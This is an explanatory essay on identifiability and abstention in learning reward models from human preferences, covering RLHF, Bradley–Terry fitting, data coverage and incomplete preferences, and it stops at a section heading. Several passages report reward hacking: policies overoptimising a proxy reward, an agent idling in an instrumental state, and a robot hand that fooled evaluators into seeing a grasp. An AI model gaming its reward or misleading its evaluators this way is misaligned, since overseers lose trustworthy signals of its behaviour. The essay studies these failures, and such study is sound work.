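# Identifiability and abstention in learning reward models from preferences

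## What a reward model is, and three ways of having to answer

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Its makers want the scores to rank responses according to some target preferences, usually those of paid annotators who follow a developer's guidelines. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model produces text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely.

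The scores take the place of human judgments because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and having a person judge all of it would cost far too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives this reason and scales the method up to deep neural networks. Human raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and a fitted function supplied the rest of the feedback.

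The data cover a small part of what the reward model will later score. A feature of the target preferences is identifiable if unlimited data from the given source would determine it, up to differences that do not matter for the stated use. Where the data leave the target undetermined, a reward model could in principle abstain (written ⊥) by returning no score or comparison, but ordinary reward models never do. Abstention differs from a chatbot's "I don't know", which is text that a reward model scores like any other.

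### From comparisons to a score

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the data used to train a reward model. An annotator chooses between two responses to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. One just says no, and the other says no and mentions his role in the Manhattan Project. Both are correct, so the label records a preference for detail or for brevity. The training set is a long list of such choices.

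OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants, with human data from about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, and for each one a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists both human annotators and carefully prompted language models as the usual sources of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reproduces a prompt that instructs a language model to answer A, B or, for a tie, C.

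The reward model usually starts out as a language model too. A language model's final layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward model's makers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. The network takes in the prompt and the response together, and its output at the last token is the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x.

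The data contain choices and no scores, so training needs an assumption that links the two. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies it, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for reward modelling. Under this assumption the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference of their rewards:

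P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equivalently, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

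Gaps add up, so the assumption also predicts preferences between options that nobody has compared. Suppose that 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. The gap between A and C must then be 2.20, which predicts that 90% prefer A to C. Real people may not behave that way.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator passed over. A gap of 1.10 in the right direction costs 0.29, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.39. If one pair comes up many times and annotators choose y₁ in 75% of cases, the average loss at a gap of Δ is −0.75 ln σ(Δ) − 0.25 ln(1 − σ(Δ)). Its derivative is σ(Δ) − 0.75, which is zero exactly when Δ = ln 3. For pairs in the data, then, the loss pulls the gap towards the log odds of people's actual choices. (Only gaps enter the formula,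 so comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every score; InstructGPT's developers set the zero point by hand.)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the formula as a tractable likelihood and a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and does not claim that human values are literally scalar. Christiano and colleagues had already modified the formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. They did this because the original formula makes a contrary choice almost impossible when the gap in reward is large enough, whereas people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious.

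### A number for any text

Xu and colleagues say this training aims to produce a model that can "score any response" to a prompt. Lambert's sample implementation does this by taking a sequence of tokens and returning one number. The code has no exception for sequences whose score would be meaningless, so it also returns a number for a response in a language absent from the comparisons or for a string of random characters.

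Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open-source reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies hold about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The models scored even word fragments, emoji, bits of computer code and variations of whitespace. One model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "ransomware" −9.38, which seems sensible, but the rankings differed starkly between models, even between models from the same developer.

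Probably no annotator ever compared a run of spaces with a fragment of code, but there is no way to tell this from the scores. The disagreement between models is at least a hint that the scores lack a basis, though it does not prove it, since the models differ in size and underlying network and may differ in training data. Christiano and colleagues had used disagreement within an ensemble of predictors to decide which clips to send to raters next.

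### The search for high scores

A baseless score on a strange text does harm mainly if someone produces the text. This is hard to rule out, because developers use reward models to search for texts with high scores.

The simplest search is best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from a language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model before any optimisation against the reward is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions, and here it is a model that picks text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the KL divergence to measure how far selection moves from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over texts from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one. For best-of-N it equals ln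 N − (N − 1)/N. Sixteen candidates give 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give only about 10.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution:

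π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Every text keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 1, a text that scores 1.10 above another becomes three times as likely relative to it. At β = 0.02, the value that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports, the factor is 3 to the power of 50, or about 7 × 10²³. A finite training run may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula makes plain how a single unfounded high score can outweigh the rarity of the text that got it.

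Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, so developers can train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward, β ln(π/π_ref) up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and this reward also has a value for every text that both the policy and the reference model can produce.

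Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy is optimized further against a reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxies on its choices. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth for testing. As best-of-N or reinforcement learning raised a proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, they could fit the gold score with d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are constants for a given proxy. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the initial one but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

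Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the limit to the amount of data. In their theoretical model every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A prompt makes a fraction p of all responses admissible, and annotators compare M pairs. No policy within K nats of the reference policy can then gain more than

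s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

over it on average. The part of the bound that involves M has a short proof. M comparisons touch at most 2M responses. The data carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average, and picking it gains nothing. A policy can at best find the top response among the roughly 2pM that are admissible and that somebody compared, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly. If every response is admissible, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 38%.

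Independence is a strong assumption, because it means a comparison of two responses reveals nothing about a third. Developers fit neural networks to comparisons because they expect similar responses to deserve similar scores. Even so, a law of the same form closely fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments with real networks, with R² between 97% and 99%. In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Networks do generalise across similar texts, but on this evidence the policy is still subject to the slow growth.

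### Target, predictor and learner

"Having to answer" can be a property of people's preferences, the function that predicts them, or the algorithm that produces that function.

The target is what people prefer. It is total if, for any two responses, people prefer one or consider them equally good, and partial if they do neither for some pairs. For example, a diner may rank all the bakeries in town and all the sushi counters but have no view on whether the best bakery beats the best sushi counter, which makes the diner's preferences partial. A restaurant guide that awards stars to both puts them on one scale anyway, so its ranking is total.

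In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, raters saw two short video clips and could choose one, call them equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. An "equal" verdict counted as half a vote for each clip. Pairs that raters could not compare were left out of the data, but the fitted function still scored every clip. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions a tie as an occasional third option for raters, and InstructGPT's labelers could mark ties, which the developers dropped before training the reward model. A tie is still an answer, unlike a failure to compare. But once developers discard either kind of verdict, the training set has no record of the pairs that people could not or would not order, so the network cannot learn from it where to abstain. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot reveal this problem, because the gold model scores every text and so makes the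 target total by construction. Learning theorists use the term "partial concept class" for a set of candidate targets that may each be undefined on some inputs.

The fitted function is the predictor. A total predictor gives an answer on every input, while a partial predictor gives no answer on some inputs. A kitchen scale that shows an error message for anything over five kilograms is a partial predictor of a total target, since heavier objects still have a weight. A standard reward model is total. Subtracting one response's score from another's also gives a total preference predictor, a function that takes two responses and predicts which one is preferred, or the probability that the first is.

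The learner is the algorithm that turns data into a predictor. A total learner outputs a hypothesis for every possible finite dataset, while a partial learner may output none for some. A total learner can produce partial predictors, and a partial learner can produce total ones. A polling firm that publishes nothing until it has interviewed a thousand people, and then publishes a forecast for every district, is a partial learner with total predictors. A weather service that issues a map each morning from whatever reports have come in, but leaves regions without a station blank, is a total learner with partial predictors. In practice, developers train reward models without requiring a minimum amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, though they still gave scores.

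The usual pipeline therefore combines a total learner with a total predictor, even though the target may well be partial. The central question is whether having to answer everywhere prevents a model from identifying the target, or only hides where it has failed to do so.

A simple argument favours the milder answer. If a reward model abstains on some responses, we can give each of those responses an arbitrary score. The resulting model is total, meaning it scores every response, and it keeps all the original's correct scores. We lose only the record of which scores were filled in. But this works only if we can tell when the model has abstained. If it abstains by running forever without returning anything, we never reach a point where we can fill in a score. The argument also covers only a finished predictor, and requiring the learner to output a total predictor at every stage might rule out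 some ways of learning altogether. The arbitrary scores can also cause harm under optimisation. If one of them is very high and the reference policy can produce that response, best-of-N with enough candidates will eventually draw the response and select it.

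## What comparisons determine about a reward function

A reward model that scores every text gives some scores that the comparisons support and others that they leave open. We can separate the two by asking what unlimited comparisons would determine. This depends on which responses annotators compare and on the assumed link between reward and choice.

### Data sources, uses and invariances

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the data and the purpose of a reward function in the same terms. A data source is a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data that R would generate in unlimited supply, such as the probability of each possible choice. If the true reward function is R*, a learner that fits the data perfectly could end up with any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*).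 The source therefore divides all reward functions into classes whose members generate identical data, and Skalse and colleagues call this division the invariance partition of f. A change that keeps a reward function inside its class is an invariance, and no amount of data from that source can reveal it.

A use of the reward function is also a function, g. It takes R and returns whatever the developer wants, perhaps the best of ten responses or an optimal policy, and its partition groups the reward functions that give the same result. The data suffice for the use when

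f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂,

which means that every class of f lies inside a class of g. Take the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. It does not matter for best-of-N selection, because adding 5 to every score leaves the same response on top. It does matter for a filter that rejects every response with a score below zero, so comparisons alone do not suffice for that use.

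If a source lacks the information needed for a particular use, no further computation on its data can supply it, but a second source may help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources combined leave less ambiguity than either leaves alone, provided that neither is at least as informative as the other.

### Noisy choices carry more information than perfect ones

The theorems concern sequential tasks, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and each transition earns a reward. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of transitions, and a fragment is a finite stretch of a trajectory. The return G is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A chatbot's reply can be modeled as a single action or as a sequence of tokens.

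Boltzmann comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula with returns in place of scores. The annotator picks fragment 2 over fragment 1 with probability σ(β(G₂ − G₁)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. If annotators compare every pair of possible fragments, the choice probabilities determine the whole reward function, except for the reward of transitions that cannot happen. They also determine the reward's additive constant, because some pairs compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero.

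Comparisons of complete trajectories from the agent's starting states determine less about the reward function. They give no information about transitions the agent cannot reach, and some forms of potential shaping do not affect them. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Arriving in a state then adds an amount to the return and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so over a whole trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift equally and no choice probability changes.

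Annotators who never err reveal less about a reward function through their choices than annotators who sometimes do. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes a noiseless choice. In some environments, noiseless choices also stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which error-free comparisons of outcomes don't determine the best action. An agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning r and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if r is above 10. An annotator who compares the outcomes and never errs will prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss whether r is 11 or 9, so the data are the same in both cases, even though the agent should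 gamble when r is 11 and take the safe option when r is 9.

Boltzmann noise makes the two cases distinguishable because the annotator's error rate depends on the size of the gap. At β = 1, the annotator picks the safe option over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if r is 11, and about once in 8,100 if r is 9. Unlimited data would reveal the difference, but a realistic dataset would probably contain no such mistakes. A less reliable annotator would be far more useful here, because at β = 0.1 the rates are 25% and 29%. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise.

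### Which ambiguities matter

Potential shaping and positive scaling never change which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. The rewards of unreachable transitions do not matter as long as those transitions stay unreachable. Boltzmann comparisons are therefore enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons are not always enough, because a change that preserves only the order of rewards can alter the value of a gamble.

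The scale of a reward function matters in RLHF with a KL penalty, even though it does not affect which policy is optimal without the penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving the coefficient on the KL penalty.

A change of environment can turn a harmless ambiguity into a serious one. Suppose that an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so a learner who only watches an expert's decisions cannot tell them apart. If the probability of outcome 1 rises to 0.9, the averages become 1 and 81. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data depend only on such averages, the learned reward can take any expected value for every action whose consequences have changed.

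Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because the annotator sees which outcome occurred. They still do not determine the reward of states that are unreachable in the training environment, and some of those states may be reachable in a new one. If the reachable states of the two environments differ greatly, the learned reward in the new environment depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

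Policy training for language models creates a similar situation. Any string of tokens is possible in principle from the start, but the reference policy produces only a small share of them with any frequency, and annotators compare a much smaller share. The theorems on comparisons assume that annotators compare every pair repeatedly. Without that assumption, the comparisons may not determine the difference in reward between two responses, even ordinary, reachable ones.

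### Two pairs that nobody connects

Suppose that annotators compare response A with B, and C with D, but never one of the first pair with one of the second. They prefer A to B 75% of the time and C to D 60% of the time. The following scores fit these data for every number c:

r(A) = 1.1, r(B) = 0, r(C) = 0.4 + c, r(D) = c.

The likelihood depends only on r(A) − r(B) = 1.1 and r(C) − r(D) = 0.4, so the comparisons can't determine c, even though the predicted probability that A beats C, σ(0.7 − c), depends on it.

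| c | A over B | C over D | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The data are consistent with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and a million more comparisons of the same two kinds would not narrow that range. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the data suffice for choosing between A and B but not for choosing the best of the four.

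A total reward model must still give all four responses a score, so it settles on one value of c. Suppose first that the model stores a separate score for each response. Each gradient step on a pair raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the pair's sum stays constant. If all four scores start at zero, training ends with A at 0.55, B at −0.55, C at 0.2 and D at −0.2, and the model predicts that A beats C 59% of the time. If C and D start at 2 instead, they end at 2.2 and 1.8, and the prediction falls to 16%, even though the training loss is the same in both runs.

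Real networks compute scores from features that responses share, so the architecture matters too. Suppose a crude model's score is just the number of words times a weight, A has 410 words and B 300, and C has 40 more words than D. A weight of 0.01 per word then fits both comparisons exactly. If D has 500 words, c is 2 and A probably loses to C. If D has 100 words, c is −2 and A almost certainly wins. A model that counts examples instead of words could fit the same two comparisons and predict the opposite result for A and C.

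A partial preference predictor could output 75% for A over B, 60% for C over D, and ⊥ (an abstention) for A against C. In this example, it would keep everything that the data determine. The total model outputs a number for A against C as well, and nothing in its output distinguishes that 21% or 94%, which the data don't determine, from the 75%, which they do.

### Connected comparisons and data coverage

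We can draw each response as a point and join two points whenever annotators compare them. The graph is connected if a path of comparisons links every pair of responses. For a finite set of responses to one prompt, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if the graph is connected and some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the choice probabilities, those scores are unique up to an additive constant, because score gaps add up along any path between two responses. If the graph has m separate connected parts, each part has its own constant, so m − 1 offsets between parts remain free. In the example above, m is 2 and c is the free offset.

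Comparing one item from each of two unconnected groups removes the ambiguity between them. If annotators compare B with D and split evenly, c is 0 and A should beat C 67% of the time. With finite data, though, any error in estimating c carries over to every prediction between the groups. An even split over 100 comparisons leaves a standard error of 0.2 in the log odds, so a 95% interval for c runs from about −0.4 to 0.4. The predicted chance that A beats C then ranges from 57% to 75%, even if annotators have compared the original pairs millions of times.

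Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons usually don't determine how rewards compare across prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. This is harmless when the rewards are only used to rank responses to the same prompt. Responses that nobody has compared with anything are a bigger problem, because the data don't determine their rewards relative to any other response. There are many of these, since annotators compare only a handful of responses to each prompt and a language model can write an enormous number of others.

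Data coverage is the extent to which the comparison data span the responses that the model will later score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take a strict version of this condition from causal inference, the study of what would happen under different interventions. Showing an annotator a prompt and two responses counts as a treatment, and the choice is the outcome. They make three assumptions:

- The recorded choice is the one that this annotator would make when shown this pair.
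- Which pair an annotator sees is unrelated to the annotator's preferences.
- Every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing. This is positivity, or overlap if it must hold separately for each kind of user.

Together these assumptions make the choice probability identifiable for every pair, and under the Bradley–Terry model the difference in reward as well. Overlap is a stronger condition than a connected graph, since it requires every pair to be compared directly. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the difference in reward for a missing pair can be inferred from a chain of comparisons, but the accuracy of that inference depends on how well the assumption holds.

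The second assumption can fail when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, may both ask specialised questions and like technical answers more than other users do. The third assumption fails for raw text, because almost none of the possible pairs appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with a condition on features. If a limited set of features determines the reward, and every combination of those features has some chance of appearing, then comparisons of other texts with the same features reveal the preference between two unseen texts.

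Shared features can still fail to determine the reward in ordinary data. Complete answers tend to be long, so short and complete ones are rare. Suppose that the true reward adds u if an answer is complete and subtracts v if it is long, and that in the data every complete answer is long and every incomplete answer is short. If annotators prefer the complete answer 75% of the time, the data determine only that u − v is 1.1. The values u = 1.1 and v = 0 fit, and so do u = 4.1 and v = 3. The first pair implies that people do not care whether a complete answer is short or long, while the second implies that they prefer the short one 95% of the time. A network needs shared features to score unseen text sensibly, but they connect two islands correctly only if the network relies on the right features and the data separate their effects.

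### What an annotator's choice measures

So far the choice has depended only on the rewards of the things compared. Knox and colleagues call this the partial return model, since it scores a segment of behaviour by the rewards earned within it. They propose regret as an alternative. Let V*(s) be the return that an agent would collect from state s onwards by acting optimally. In a task without discounting or chance, the regret of a segment is

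V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)).

Suppose that an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal five steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that annotators choose between them at random. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the logistic formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, it predicts that annotators prefer the first segment 98% of the time, which seems closer to what people would do. In a grid-world delivery task, regret also predicted human participants' choices better than partial return did.

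The two models differ in what a learner can identify. If annotators choose by regret and compare every pair of segments of a given length an unlimited number of times, their choices determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. The proof uses the fact that a segment is optimal exactly when its regret is zero. Optimal segments therefore rank highest, and their actions are the optimal ones in each state.

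Partial return offers no such guarantee, even with noisy choices. Raising the reward per step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to two segments of equal length, so no choice probability changes, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. This is consistent with the theorem that Boltzmann comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely, because that theorem relies on comparisons between fragments of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length. Two analyses that share a choice model can therefore reach different conclusions about identifiability only because annotators see different pairs.

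Developers usually fit the partial return formula regardless of how people choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) shows that if people choose by regret, the fitted function is the optimal advantage. This is the expected return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, minus the expected return from behaving optimally throughout. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others. Treating it as a reward does no harm if the fit is exact, because no policy can earn more than 0 in total and always taking the best action earns 0.

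If errors in the fitted reward function give some loop of states a positive total reward, the agent earns most by circling forever. If they make every loop's total negative, it earns most by ending the task, even when it should continue. This explanation was a good predictor of performance differences across 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, all with simulated preferences.

The same paper applies this reading to chatbots. Developers commonly train each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. This choice is hard to justify if annotators choose by partial return. If they choose by regret, the fitted function already accounts for how the conversation could continue, and the discount factor makes no difference.

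The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that annotators understand the environment. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a robot looking for treasure to its right, and an annotator who approves of a step to the left because they wrongly believe that the left edge of the grid wraps round to the right. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap, and assumes that the annotator chooses by regret, will conclude that the annotator values the left edge for its own sake.

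Marklund and Van Roy instead score a partial trajectory by its bootstrapped return, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T), where V(s_T) is the future reward the annotator expects from the final state. They assume that some reward function expresses the annotator's preferences over whole futures, and that the annotator judges partial trajectories by one consistent picture of how things will continue. Under these assumptions, they prove that if a pair (r, V) reproduces all the annotator's preferences between partial trajectories, then r expresses the annotator's preferences over whole futures, even if the beliefs behind V are false. Trajectories that end in the same state show why goals can be separated from beliefs. V cancels when they are compared, so the preference between them depends only on r.

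### When the data determine the wrong function

A learner that omits V from the formula can learn a badly wrong reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who choose by bootstrapped return and a learner that assumes they choose by partial return. If annotators compare single steps from a shared starting state, and the comparisons connect all states, then with unlimited data the learned reward is V plus a constant. The comparisons cover every state and determine a unique answer, but that answer measures the return expected from each state onward rather than the reward for being there.

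The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. Success leads to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where the agent may stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a reward of M, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the intended policy takes about 102 steps to complete a cycle and earns 19 per cycle, or 0.19 per step. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state has a value of 18.6 and the goal has a value of 19.8. A policy optimized with these values as rewards can collect 18.6 per step by staying in the instrumental state, but only about 0.38 per step by completing the cycle. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely more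 than 1 when ε is small.

An exact advantage function would not have caused this failure. It assigns every action a reward of at most 0, so the agent gains nothing by waiting in a promising state, whereas a value function rewards the agent again for each step it waits. How much this matters for real systems is uncertain. The theorem covers one small environment, and the paper predicts similar failures in others but does not prove them.

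Annotators can also misjudge what the system has done. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the approval to the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred. If the learner knows how evaluators form such beliefs, feedback determines their values up to an ambiguity, which vanishes when the believed features vary enough across what evaluators are shown. This is another coverage condition, but it applies to beliefs instead of texts, and knowing the beliefs is a demanding requirement.

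### Comparisons made with little attention

Xing studies annotators who understand the task but do not look closely. The log odds of a choice become

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that careful thought would reveal, β is the attention that the annotator gives to this particular pair, and η is a default such as a liking for familiar formats. An even split can now mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice. Ordinary reward modelling treats both cases as a small gap.

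If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, all reward gaps shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If attention varies between pairs, the ranking can change. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and attention β is 0.1 for pairs that include A and 1 for B against C. Annotators then prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 73%, so the majority is correct for every pair. But with equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.075 for A and 1.206 for B, so it ranks B first.

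In this example, no set of scores can explain the choices. If one could, the log odds around any cycle would sum to zero, but from A to B to C and back to A they sum to 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Xing finds cyclic patterns beyond sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. This check can't detect a problem in a comparison graph without cycles, because such a graph always fits some set of scores perfectly. Some defaults also pass the check on every cycle. For example, if every response gets a fixed bonus for its format, the bonus becomes part of its score.

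More labels cannot separate attention from reward, because the choice probabilities depend on the two only through their product. Log odds of 0.1 could come from a reward gap of 1 and attention of 0.1, or from a gap of 0.1 and full attention. With a default of 0.3, they could even come from a gap of −0.2, which favors the other response. Xing concludes that choices alone cannot in general separate reward, attention and defaults, whatever the estimator. Even when attention is known, the number of labels needed to find out which response is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²), for attention β and reward gap Δ, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times the labels. A comparison that links two otherwise unconnected groups of responses may therefore carry almost no information if attention is low.

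### Recovering preferences from finite data

Economists have a more encouraging result that does not depend on a formula for choice probabilities. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) ask when preferences fitted to a finite but growing set of choices converge to the true ones. The fitted preferences are total, meaning they rank every pair of alternatives, including those that nobody has been offered.

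Their conditions restrict both the preferences and the experiment. Preferences must be continuous, so that if x is better than y, anything close enough to x is better than anything close enough to y. They must also be locally strict, which means that if x is at least as good as y, some x′ arbitrarily close to x is strictly better than some y′ arbitrarily close to y. This rules out whole regions of indifference. The candidate preferences must form a closed class, so that a limit of candidates is also a candidate. The alternatives in the experiment must come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and the experimenter must eventually offer every pair of alternatives in the experiment.

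These conditions leave only one candidate. To see why, suppose that two candidates agree on every pair in the experiment but disagree elsewhere, so that the first ranks x at least as high as y and the second ranks y strictly above x. By continuity, the second also ranks y′ strictly above x′ for every pair (x′, y′) close enough to (x, y). By local strictness, the first ranks x′ strictly above y′ for at least one of these pairs, and by continuity it does the same for all pairs close enough to that one. The experiment includes some of those pairs, so the candidates disagree within the experiment, which contradicts the assumption. The result extends to annotators who make mistakes, provided that they choose the better option more than half the time. An estimator that picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest recorded choices then converges to the true ranking.

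For reward models, the conditions on the experiment are the hardest to meet. Annotators see responses that resemble the reference policy's output, but training moves the policy towards responses that do not. It is also unclear what "close" should mean for texts, since adding one "not" can reverse an answer's meaning. Finally, the theorem recovers only the order of the responses. This is enough for best-of-N selection, but training with a KL penalty also requires the size of the reward gaps between them.

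Still, the theorem partly answers the question about total predictors. A learner can answer everywhere and still converge to the target if the data and a correct link from reward to choice determine that target. When they do not, as with A and C, a total model uses its inductive bias to fill in the missing comparison, and nothing in the score indicates this.

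## Preferences that no single ranking represents

A reward model that gives each response one number produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the training data contain. The ranking is complete because, for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It is transitive because if r(A) exceeds r(B) and r(B) exceeds r(C), then r(A) exceeds r(C). The identifiability results mostly assume that a true reward function exists and address whether comparisons can identify it. But a person may have no ranking of two responses, and members of a group may rank them differently.

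### Indifference and incomparability

Someone who prefers neither of two options may find them equally good or may be unable to rank them. You can distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. If neither career seems better even after this improvement, they were not equally good to begin with.

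Philosophers disagree about what this test shows. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate which career is better. Ruth Chang thinks the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Others think one career may be better, but we don't know which. This last view is the most favorable to reward models, because it leaves a correct complete ranking for them to learn, even if annotators cannot report it.

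The test also works on comparison data. Suppose that annotators choose at random when they cannot rank two responses, and that A+ is a slightly improved version of A. They split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but choose A+ over A 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two even splits require all three responses to have the same score, which contradicts the 90%. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit scores A+ about 0.58 above B and B about 0.58 above A. The model then predicts that annotators choose A+ over B 64% of the time and B over A 64% of the time, although they have neither preference.

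*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) cites empirical work as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. One example is someone who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A scalar reward cannot represent this lack of a ranking, so at best it approximates the person's preferences.

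### A set of utilities that must all agree

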